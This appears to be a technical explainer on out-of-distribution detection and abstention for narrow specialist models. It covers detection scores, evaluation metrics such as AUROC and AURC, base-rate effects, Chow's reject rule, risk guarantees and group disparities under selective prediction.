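# Out-of-distribution detection and abstention for narrow specialist models

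## Specialist models, scope and the decision to abstain

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a model's training data. A system can respond to such an input by abstaining, which means giving no answer, or by deferring, which means passing the input to another model or to a person. Both OOD detection and abstention are relevant to specialist models, which are trained or adapted for a bounded set of tasks. A specialist's scope is the set of inputs its owner intends it to answer, but nothing in an ordinary specialist stops it from returning an output for inputs outside that scope.

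In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) trained an image network called ResNet-50 to classify microscope images of colon tissue into six types, then showed it handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The network computes one number per tissue type, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all six exponentials. The probabilities add up to one for any image, so the largest is always at least one sixth, even for a handwritten 7. The network has no output for "not tissue", so it labels the digit as the tissue type with the highest probability.

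The obvious fix, refusing whenever the largest probability is low, works badly on this classifier. A cutoff strict enough to catch 95% of the digits also rejected 38.2% of the tissue images the classifier was supposed to handle. The paper's abstract gives 53% for the digits, but that figure is the average over eight foreign image collections. For individual collections, the rejection rate for tissue images ranges from 3.3% for chest X-rays to 96.1% for photographs of textures. Chest X-rays are the only other medical images in the set, yet they were the easiest to catch, so human intuition about what looks foreign is a poor guide here.

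### Three kinds of specialist

Some specialist models are trained from scratch on collected data. Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 this way. Nobody can fully specify the support of collected data, meaning the full set of inputs that the source could produce, however rarely, because only a sample is available.

Other specialist models are trained from scratch on examples from a data generator, a program such as a grammar or a simulator that produces them by rule. In principle, the model's owner can then check whether the program could have produced a given input. This may be easy for a sentence and a grammar, but it is not easy to tell whether a flight simulator could have produced a particular photograph.

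A specialist can also be a general model, trained on broad data, that its owner has narrowed by fine-tuning it on one task, removing parts of it, or training it to refuse other requests. The colon classifier above is an example, since it started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For such a model, "the training distribution" could mean either the broad or the narrow data, and from here on it means the narrow data. The broad data still matter because the model may keep abilities it learned from them.

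Real systems mix these. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a detector that finds the runway in a picture taken from a landing aircraft. They started with a pretrained network and trained it on synthetic aerial views rendered in Google Earth Studio.

### Familiar, in scope, correct

It is easy to confuse three questions about an input: whether it came from the training distribution, whether it falls within the scope the model's owner set, and whether the model will answer it correctly.

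In the runway system, Dario and colleagues give each question its own monitor with its own evidence. For scope, they check the aircraft's position and attitude, which in flight would come from other sensors. For familiarity, they measure the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flag any picture with an extreme value. To predict errors, they compare the network's internal activity with activity recorded during correct detections. Blurring the picture does not change the position data, so the scope check still passes.

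An input can resemble the training data and still be out of scope. The owner's specification for the runway detector includes a cone of permitted approaches, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out and within set angles. When Dario and colleagues checked the training pictures against that cone, only 7,868 of 12,212 (about 64%) lay inside it. They removed the other 4,344 before training. If they had kept those pictures, a familiarity monitor would have treated out-of-scope approaches as normal.

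An input can also be unfamiliar but in scope. The detector learned only from synthetic images, so real cockpit footage of a normal approach in clear daylight is unfamiliar to it, even though the system is meant to handle such footage.

The familiarity of an input does not determine whether a classifier gets it right, as Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They took a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and brightened the test pictures. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at twice the brightness and 37.9% at four times. The pictures at twice the brightness do not look like the training data, but refusing them all would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. The classifier also got 127 of its own 50,000 training pictures wrong, although these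 are the most familiar inputs it could receive.

Whether an input is in scope does not determine whether the model gets it right. A runway detector may well find the runway in a picture taken from outside the permitted cone. Dario and colleagues acknowledge this but leave the case out of their scheme, reasoning that nobody should give the model such pictures. A model can also fail on an input that is in scope. Suppose the owner of the colon classifier promises that it will handle any colon slide. The full dataset has nine tissue types, but Yang and colleagues held three of them out of training, so the classifier cannot correctly label a slide of a held-out type even though the slide is in scope.

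A gate is any component that decides whether the system answers an input or releases an output. Guérin and colleagues argue that this decision should be based on whether the model's output is correct, rather than whether the input is out of distribution (OOD). One of their reasons is that OOD has no clear boundary. For example, it is unclear whether a picture at twice the normal brightness counts. They also used the true labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would have stopped. Even in the most favourable case, where every OOD picture belonged to a class the model had never seen, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The remaining errors were on in-distribution pictures. Averly and Chao reach the same position in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. They would refuse any input that the deployed model gets wrong, so a more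 robust model would refuse fewer inputs.

One number cannot serve both purposes well, because the best score for each depends on different quantities. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) set out both scores in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. The best score for separating foreign inputs from familiar ones is a likelihood ratio, the input's probability density under the foreign distribution divided by its density under the training distribution. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more foreign inputs at the same rate of false alarms. The ratio does not include the model's error. The best score for avoiding wrong answers is the model's expected error on the input, which can be defined without reference to a foreign distribution. A blurred slide that could be either of two known tissues scores low on the ratio and high on expected error.

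The case for correctness as the criterion is strong for a classifier with a fixed list of labels, but weaker for a specialist cut down from a general model, whose owner may want it to refuse even when its answer would have been right. A model meant only for tax questions might give perfectly good medical advice, and a gate built to catch errors would let that advice through. Correctness is also hard to observe. Dario and colleagues call the set of inputs a model gets right "purely theoretical", because finding its edges would require the true answer for every possible input. Guérin and colleagues reply that a labelled test set is enough for comparing detectors, which seems right for that limited purpose.

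Guérin and colleagues use "model scope" for the set of inputs the model answers correctly, and Dario and colleagues follow them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), an input is out of model scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features its prediction normally relies on. Neither definition matches scope in the owner's sense, for which the nearest engineering term is "operational design domain", the operating conditions a system is designed for.

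### Kinds of shift

Under semantic shift, a model receives inputs that have no valid answer among its labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct labels stay the same, as when the cats and dogs are photographed with a noisier camera or drawn as cartoons. Abstaining may discard a correct answer under covariate shift but never does under semantic shift.

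Most researchers use "out of distribution" to mean semantic shift, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), though some want a detector to flag covariate shift as well. Their results are not comparable unless they state which shifts they want to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, by Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), gives an example from models that classify networks such as molecules. A molecule of a known class from a new source is in-distribution if the task is to find new classes, but OOD if the task is to find new sources. The two kinds of shift also have no sharp boundary, since enough added brightness turns a picture of a dog into a white square, and then no label is valid.

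Semantic shifts differ in how far the input is from the specialist's domain. In-domain OOD inputs belong to an unseen class from the same kind of data, like the three held-out tissue types. Out-of-domain OOD inputs are a different kind of data, like the handwritten digits. As one would expect, the tissue is much harder to catch on average. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) later tested ResNet-50 specialists on eight narrow datasets in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, using a score based on distance from the training examples. The detector had to refuse about 26% of legitimate images to catch 95% of the out-of-domain ones, and about 70% of legitimate images to catch 95% of those from held-out classes.

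Out-of-domain images can be harder to detect than unseen classes within the model's domain. In the 2025 experiments on satellite images, the simple probability cutoff performed slightly worse on out-of-domain pictures than on unseen types of land. Yang and colleagues attribute such results to domain feature collapse, in which the model loses the features that mark what kind of image it has received.

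### Scores, thresholds and what papers report

A detection score measures how unfamiliar an input looks, and the system refuses any input whose score exceeds a threshold. (Some authors flip the sign, so that a high score means familiar.) A false rejection is a refusal of an in-scope input, and a false acceptance is an answer to an out-of-scope one. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

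Researchers usually summarise an OOD score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen OOD input as more foreign than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC averages a detector's performance over all thresholds, but a deployed gate uses only one. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) show that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many out-of-distribution inputs at a given threshold. They tested ODIN, a detector that works from a classifier's output probabilities, on a CIFAR-10 model. Its AUROC was 0.99 on one out-of-distribution dataset, 0.98 on another and 0.90 on photographs of house numbers. At a single threshold that accepted 95% of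 the CIFAR-10 images, it missed 4.3% of the first dataset, 11.4% of the second and 50.9% of the house numbers.

The other common figure is FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, which has two incompatible definitions. Yang and colleagues set the threshold to flag 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of in-distribution inputs refused along with them. Li and colleagues set it to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs and report the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted, which averaged above 60% for scores computed from the outputs of ImageNet classifiers.

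The two conventions can give very different figures for the same detector. Suppose its scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on familiar inputs and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 on foreign ones. Its AUROC is 0.91. The first convention gives 61%, the share of familiar inputs the detector must refuse in order to catch 95% of foreign ones. The second gives 25%, the share of foreign inputs it lets through when the threshold passes 95% of familiar ones.

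Authors do not always say whether they set the FPR@95 threshold on OOD or in-distribution data. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists studies that cite one another but switch between the two conventions without comment. The medical benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) nominally treats OOD images as the positive class, which suggests a threshold set on OOD data, but its definition of FPR@95 sets the threshold on in-distribution data. The latter is closer to practice for someone running a gate, because they always have in-distribution data but seldom have a representative sample of the OOD inputs the model will receive.

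### When out-of-scope inputs are rare

None of these figures depends on how common out-of-scope inputs are. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, notes this for AUROC. The share of refusals that are correct does depend on how common those inputs are. When they are rare, AUROC can look too optimistic, as *What Information Matters?* (2026) also cautions.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 inputs (2%) are out of scope, and the gate accepts 95% of in-scope inputs and wrongly accepts 40% of out-of-scope inputs. It refuses 490 of the 9,800 in-scope inputs. It accepts 80 of the 200 out-of-scope inputs and refuses the other 120. Only 120 of the 610 refusals, about one in five, are therefore correct.

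The same gate looks very different as the base rate, the share of out-of-scope inputs, changes:

| Out-of-scope share of 10,000 inputs | Out-of-scope inputs answered | Correct refusals | False rejections | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8 | 12 | 499 | 2.3% |
| 2% | 80 | 120 | 490 | 19.7% |
| 10% | 400 | 600 | 450 | 57.1% |
| 50% | 2,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 92.3% |

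A test set with equal numbers of in-scope and out-of-scope inputs corresponds to the bottom row. A specialist behind a well-labelled form, where nearly everyone asks an in-scope question, is probably near the top. For this gate, correct refusals outnumber false ones only when out-of-scope inputs exceed about 7.7% of traffic. At a base rate of 2%, the owner would have to cut false rejections from 5% to about 1.2%, without letting more out-of-scope inputs through, for correct refusals to match false ones. If false rejections stay at 5% and a person reviews every refusal, most of the inputs they review will be ones the specialist could have handled.

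The base rate of out-of-scope inputs also changes which errors matter. Suppose the specialist is wrong on 6.3% of the in-scope inputs it answers, the CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate on its unaltered test images. At a base rate of 2%, it gives about 587 wrong answers to in-scope inputs and 80 answers to out-of-scope inputs for every 10,000 inputs it receives. Coverage, the share of inputs answered, is 93.9%, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers, is about 7.1%. A perfect scope gate would reduce selective risk only to 6.3%.

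## Selective prediction: answering only when confident

Most of the wrong answers in the last example were on in-scope inputs, which a scope gate can't stop. Selective prediction targets wrong answers directly. The model attaches a confidence to each answer, and the system releases only those with high enough confidence. C. K. Chow applied this idea to character recognition in 1957, long before deep learning, and later described the optimal rule for refusing in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

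Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a refusal costs c. Let p(k) be the probability that class k is correct for a given input. Answering with class k then costs 1 − p(k) on average, which is lowest for the most probable class. Refusing costs c whatever the input, so the system should refuse when

1 − max p(k) > c.

With c = 0.1, one error is as bad as ten refusals, and the system answers only when its top probability is at least 0.9.

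Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose a network gives its top class a probability of 0.95 on a certain kind of slide but gets only 70% of those slides right. With c = 0.1, the network answers under the rule and incurs an average penalty of 0.3, when the penalty for refusing would have been 0.1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead.

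Adjusting the softmax cannot fix the estimates for an input with no valid label. A handwritten digit has zero true probability of being any tissue type, so Chow's rule would refuse it at any c below 1, but the colon classifier's outputs still add up to one.

### The risk-coverage curve

Few model owners can assign a value to c, the penalty for abstaining relative to a wrong answer. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to weigh a needless handover against a crash. They instead use coverage, the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold is loosened gives the risk-coverage curve.

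Here is the curve for ten predictions, sorted from most to least confident, of which the fourth, eighth and tenth are wrong:

| Predictions answered | Newest one is | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25.0% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
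| 7 | right | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25.0% |
| 9 | right | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30.0% |

Refusing more often does not always lower the risk. Cutting coverage from 70% to 40% raises the risk from 14.3% to 25%, because the system discards three correct answers but keeps a wrong one that it gave high confidence. If the confidence score had ranked all three errors last, the risk would have been zero at any coverage up to 70%.

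Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance from that perfect ordering the selective classification gap. Some of the gap comes from ambiguous inputs and some from a weak model, but a large part can come from the ordering itself. The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, whereas Chow's rule also depends on their values. If an owner rescales the confidences so that answers given at 0.9 are right 90% of the time, but keeps their order, the system will answer the same inputs at each coverage. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling, which divides the network's outputs by a constant before the softmax. It made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks, which does reorder the predictions,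 reduced the gap most.

The best ranking for selective prediction orders inputs by the true probability that the model is right. Heng and Soh (2025) derive this ranking from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in *Know When to Abstain*. Their optimal score is the input's density among inputs the model gets right, divided by its density among inputs the model gets wrong. The highest softmax probability is also an optimal score if it equals the true probability that the model is right.

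### AURC and AUGRC

Researchers usually compare confidence scores by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that the AURC is the mean of the selective risks at equally spaced coverages. The ten values in the table average 0.153, and a perfect ordering of the same predictions would have an AURC of 0.065.

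AURC penalizes confident errors heavily. If the error ranked fourth by confidence moves to first and the other predictions stay in the same order, AURC more than doubles, from 0.153 to 0.337. This is because the error makes the risk 100% at the lowest coverage, 50% at the next, and so on.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this weighting is a mistake. They replace selective risk with the share of all inputs, refused ones included, that receive a wrong answer. The area under the resulting curve is the AUGRC (the G stands for "generalized"), and it has a simple formula:

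AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

Here acc is the accuracy with no refusals, and AUROC_f is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the table, the right answer has higher confidence in 16 of the 21 right-wrong pairs, so AUGRC is 0.095. Moving the error from fourth to first raises AUGRC only to 0.125. The difference between how AURC and AUGRC weight confident errors grows with the size of the test. With 10,000 predictions, AURC gives the most confident error about 14 times the weight of an error in the middle of the ranking, while AUGRC gives it about twice the weight.

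The choice of measure affects which methods look best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, AURC gave a better score to a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking. The most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so AURC was largely measuring label noise. Like AUROC, neither area measures how the system will perform at the threshold its owner deploys.

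### A threshold with a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv also give a way to choose that threshold. Their method, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), takes a trained classifier, any confidence score, a labelled calibration sample, a target risk and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. SGR sorts the sample by confidence, puts a threshold in the middle, and counts the errors among the examples above it. From that count it computes an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below the target, SGR tries a more lenient threshold, and if not, a stricter one. It repeats this binary search to narrow down the threshold.

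The bound is the error rate b at which the binomial probability of seeing so few errors is exactly δ. If the system accepts 300 test cases and gets them all right, that probability is (1 − b)^300, and setting it equal to δ = 0.05 gives b = 0.0099. The owner can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate on accepted inputs is below about 1%. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

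That calculation assumes the owner fixed the threshold in advance. SGR tries several thresholds, and each adds another chance of a lucky sample, so it divides δ by the number of steps in the search. With a calibration sample of 500, the search takes nine steps, and the bound for 300 error-free accepted cases rises to about 1.7%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR with δ = 0.001, using the highest softmax probability as the confidence score. On CIFAR-10, they set the threshold with about 5,000 images and tested it on about 5,000 others. For a target risk of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. A low target reduces coverage much more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, the classifier answered only 21.3% of the images for a 2% target. SGR is still used for narrow scientific models. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to a system that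 identifies molecules from mass spectra.

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, though with a bad one SGR may return a bound well above the target. It also requires the calibration sample and later inputs to come from the same distribution, so out-of-scope inputs missing from the calibration sample can invalidate it. For example, a classifier might meet a 1% target at 78.6% coverage and then receive 10,000 inputs, of which 200 are out of scope. If it answers 40% of those 200, as the gate in the earlier example did, it gives about 77 wrong answers to in-scope inputs and 80 to out-of-scope ones. Its selective risk is then 2%, twice the guaranteed figure. An owner could include out-of-scope examples in the calibration sample and count every answer to them as an error, but the guarantee would then cover only that mixture.

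### Networks trained to refuse

SGR adds a threshold to a finished classifier, whereas *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) trains the classifier and the refusal decision together. The network has a shared body and three output heads, including a prediction head that gives the class and a selection head that gives a number between 0 and 1 for whether to answer. The owner picks a target coverage, and training minimises the error on the inputs that the selection head accepts, plus a penalty proportional to the square of any shortfall in coverage. Without the penalty, the network could achieve a low error by refusing nearly everything.

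The third head also predicts the class, but its loss counts every training example, and it is used only during training. It keeps the network from concentrating on the easy examples from the start, in which case it would never learn good features from the rest.

On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet's coverage on test images was 80.2% when the target was 75%. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by resetting the threshold on a separate set of images, which did not need labels. At 80% coverage, SelectiveNet then misclassified 0.86% of the images it answered, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network with a threshold on its highest softmax probability. The gain is modest, and the owner has to train a new network for each coverage target. The selection head also learns only from the training distribution, so its training does not prepare it for inputs from outside that distribution.

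### Confidence on mixed inputs

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested what happens when only some inputs resemble the training data. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages where each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. Each test set had 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from one of five other datasets, which drew on sources such as news articles and web snippets. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions but only 18% to 48% of the questions from the other datasets, depending on the dataset.

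A threshold on the highest softmax probability let the system answer 48.2% of the questions at 80% accuracy. Ranking every correct answer above every incorrect one would have let it answer 74.9%. The threshold fell short because the same confidence corresponded to different accuracy on different data. At a probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on the others, so any single cutoff was too strict for one group or too lenient for the other. On test sets containing only one kind of question, the softmax threshold did about as well as any other method tested.

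Kamath and colleagues improved on it with a calibrator, a small second model that predicts whether the first one is right. Its inputs were the five highest softmax probabilities, the passage length and the answer length. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a foreign dataset, then tested it with a different foreign dataset. Averaged over all 20 pairings of foreign datasets, coverage at 80% accuracy rose to 56.1%. Training the calibrator on SQuAD alone gave 53.7%, so foreign examples helped even though they came from a different dataset than those in the test.

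A perfect OOD detector would answer every SQuAD question and refuse everything else, giving 50% coverage at 81% accuracy. That beats the softmax threshold but not the calibrator, which also accepts OOD questions that the model can answer. Refusing all OOD questions is therefore too cautious, unless the owner wants the specialist to stay within its scope even when it would be right.

With both methods, low confidence was a poor sign that a question had no answer. Kamath and colleagues tested them on SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that look normal but that the passage does not answer, a very small semantic shift. When used to decide which questions to leave unanswered, the calibrator scored 54.0% and the softmax threshold 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the more common response.

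### Gaps between groups

A guarantee on average risk can also hide failures within the training distribution. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies five datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the correct label. In one, the task is to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

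The test data for each dataset was split into groups by label and irrelevant feature, and each group's accuracy was measured as the threshold rose. Average accuracy increased on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model refused more, because within that group the model was wrong more often when it was more confident.

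Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. Abstaining at low confidence removes the predictions with margins near zero and keeps those in the two tails. Suppose a group's margins follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The model's accuracy on the group is 84%, and answering only at confidence 1 or above raises it to 96%. For a group with mean −0.5 and the same standard deviation, accuracy starts at 31% and the same threshold lowers it to 18%, because most of the remaining predictions are confident and wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

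Training can reduce the problem. Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, and abstaining then raised accuracy at similar rates in every group. But this needs group labels for the training data, and the model's owner may not know which groups matter. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) raises the related concern that uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so a system that abstains when uncertain can widen existing disparities.

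The gap also weakens the SGR guarantee, which covers only the average error over the calibration sample. If a clinic sees more untreated patients than the hospital that supplied the sample, the model's error rate at the clinic can exceed the bound even if no X-ray looks unusual.

### Newer models and guarantees under shift

Recent work finds the same weakness in newer models than those in the two 2020 studies. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests large models pretrained on satellite imagery, under corruptions such as cloud and motion blur. On clean images, refusing to answer the least confident 10% raises accuracy on the rest. The gain shrinks to zero as the corruption gets worse, and it turns negative for the most overconfident models, which would be more accurate if they answered every time. Rabanser and Papernot found that the selective classification gap grew with the severity of corruption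 on CIFAR-10 images, and that it widened on tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data.

Better confidence scores recover part of the loss. Heng and Soh estimated their ratio of right to wrong by comparing an input's distance from training examples the model had classified correctly with its distance from those it had got wrong. They then combined this with the gap between the model's two highest outputs. They report a version of AURC rescaled so that 0 is perfect ordering and 1 is no better than refusing at random. For EVA, a strong ImageNet classifier, the highest softmax probability had a rescaled AURC of 0.256 on ordinary photographs and 0.319 when they mixed in sketches of the same objects. The best combined score had 0.155 and 0.172 on the same two sets. On product reviews, it only improved the result under shift from 0.401 to 0.387, so the size of the benefit depends a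 good deal on the task.

None of these scores restores the guarantee. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), which extends guarantees like SGR's with conformal methods, explicitly claims no robustness to shift. Robustness is hard to guarantee because, as *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains, a guarantee against arbitrary shift has to assume something about the shift or allow the model to abstain on some inputs. PQ learning, a 2020 framework in which P and Q are the training and test distributions, shows that abstention can make such guarantees possible.

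A system that refuses every input makes no errors and so meets any error target. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) therefore assigns infinite risk to a system with zero coverage. Its method certifies selective risk under covariate shift using labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled inputs from the new one, provided no input is more than B times as common in the new distribution as in the old. The share of all inputs that get a wrong answer can then grow at most B-fold. If B is 5, a system that answers 0.8% of all inputs wrongly before the shift will answer at most 4% wrongly afterwards.

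The condition also excludes any input that the old distribution could not produce. Handwritten digits never occur among tissue slides, so their frequency relative to the old data is infinite and no choice of B covers them. The certificate applies only if the owner keeps such inputs out by some other means.

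## Scores computed from a classifier's outputs and features

One way to keep such inputs out is to compute a detection score from the classifier itself. These scores differ in which stage of the classifier they use. The early layers turn the input into features, a list of numbers describing it. The last layer computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. In the colon classifier, an image becomes 2,048 features, then six logits, which the softmax turns into six probabilities.

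Converting features to probabilities loses information. The six logits are weighted sums of 2,048 features, so the features can change in at least 2,042 independent directions without changing any logit. The softmax then removes the overall level of the logits, because adding the same number to all of them does not change the probabilities.

### Softmax probability and energy

The maximum softmax probability is the same number that selective prediction uses as a confidence. For logits f₁ to f_K, it is

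MSP(x) = max_k exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j).

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this score on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, but most real digits scored higher, so the AUROC was still 0.90. The score did worst on out-of-distribution inputs that were close to the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on Wall Street Journal articles, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets and only 0.61 on weblogs.

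The energy score also uses the logits but keeps their overall level:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j).

Inputs with low energy are treated as familiar and those with high energy as unfamiliar. Suppose a three-class model produces logits (5, 0, 0) for one input and (15, 10, 10) for another. Both inputs have the same softmax score, a top probability of 0.987. Their energies are about −5.0 and −15.0, so the second input counts as much more familiar under the energy score.

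The identity log MSP(x) = E(x) + max_k f_k links the two scores. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) argue in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* that adding the two terms on the right cancels some of the useful signal, because familiar inputs tend to have lower energy but a higher top logit. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number top probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

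There is also a theoretical argument for energy. If the classifier's logits define a probability density over inputs, it is p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explains that Z is the same for every input, so a detector can ignore it and use energy in place of −log p(x). Liu and colleagues call energy "provably aligned" with the density of the inputs, which is too strong for an ordinary classifier because its training loss depends only on the probabilities. Adding a large number to all the logits on some inputs but not others changes the density that the energies imply, but leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, so nothing in the training favours the correct density.

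Energy therefore has to be judged by experiment. Liu and colleagues first tested it with each score's threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The softmax score then accepted 51.0% of out-of-distribution images on average, compared with 33.0% for energy. Energy raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.909 to 0.919, and lowered it from 0.885 to 0.852 on photographs of textures.

### Distances between features

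Distance scores go back a stage and compare the input's features with those of the training examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the features normally vary. The owner runs the training set through the network and averages the features of each class c to get a mean μ_c. A single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, records how the features vary around their class means. For a new input with features z, the score is

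D²(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

the squared distance to the nearest class mean. A large value counts as foreign.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) store the features of the training examples and score a new input by its distance to the k-th nearest one. This nearest-neighbour score does not use means or covariances. They set k to 50 for CIFAR-10. With k = 1, a single odd training example could make any input near it look in-distribution.

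The two scores can disagree. Suppose a network has two features, and one class has six training examples in two clumps: (−4, −1), (−4, 0), (−4, 1) and (4, −1), (4, 0), (4, 1). The mean is (0, 0). The features are uncorrelated and have variances of 16 and 2/3, so D² = x²/16 + 1.5y² for an input at (x, y).

| New input | Ordinary distance from the mean | D² | Distance to the nearest training example |
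|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 1.6 | 1 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 37.5 | 5.7 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The first two inputs are equally far from the mean, but the Mahalanobis score correctly rates (0, 5) as much more unusual, because the second feature rarely varies that much. However, it wrongly rates (0, 0) as the most familiar input possible, although that point lies in the empty space between the clumps. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this error.

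The Mahalanobis score fails at (0, 0) because it assumes that each class forms a single, normally distributed cloud. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that if every class is normal with the same covariance, the class probabilities have the form that a softmax layer computes. But a softmax layer can also separate classes whose features are not normal. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax, which gives the assumption some practical support. However, when Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on a network's features, it rejected normality for every class.

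Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis score and tested it on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the foreign inputs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the score detected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the softmax probability and 86.6% for ODIN. Shifting each input slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it, and combining scores from several layers of the network, raised the Mahalanobis score's detection rate to 96.4%. The layer weights came from a small model fitted on validation samples that included foreign images, and a model's owner may not have suitable ones. Lee and colleagues report that tuning on in-distribution data alone worked about as well.

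The nearest-neighbour score needs every feature vector to be scaled to length 1. Familiar inputs tend to have longer feature vectors, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, if a familiar input and its nearest training example both have length 10 and differ in direction by 60 degrees, they are 10 apart. A foreign input of length 2, at 80 degrees from that training example, is only 9.9 away, so it looks slightly more familiar. After scaling, the distances are 1.0 for the familiar input and 1.3 for the foreign one. On ImageNet, scaling lowered the share of foreign images accepted by 61 percentage points.

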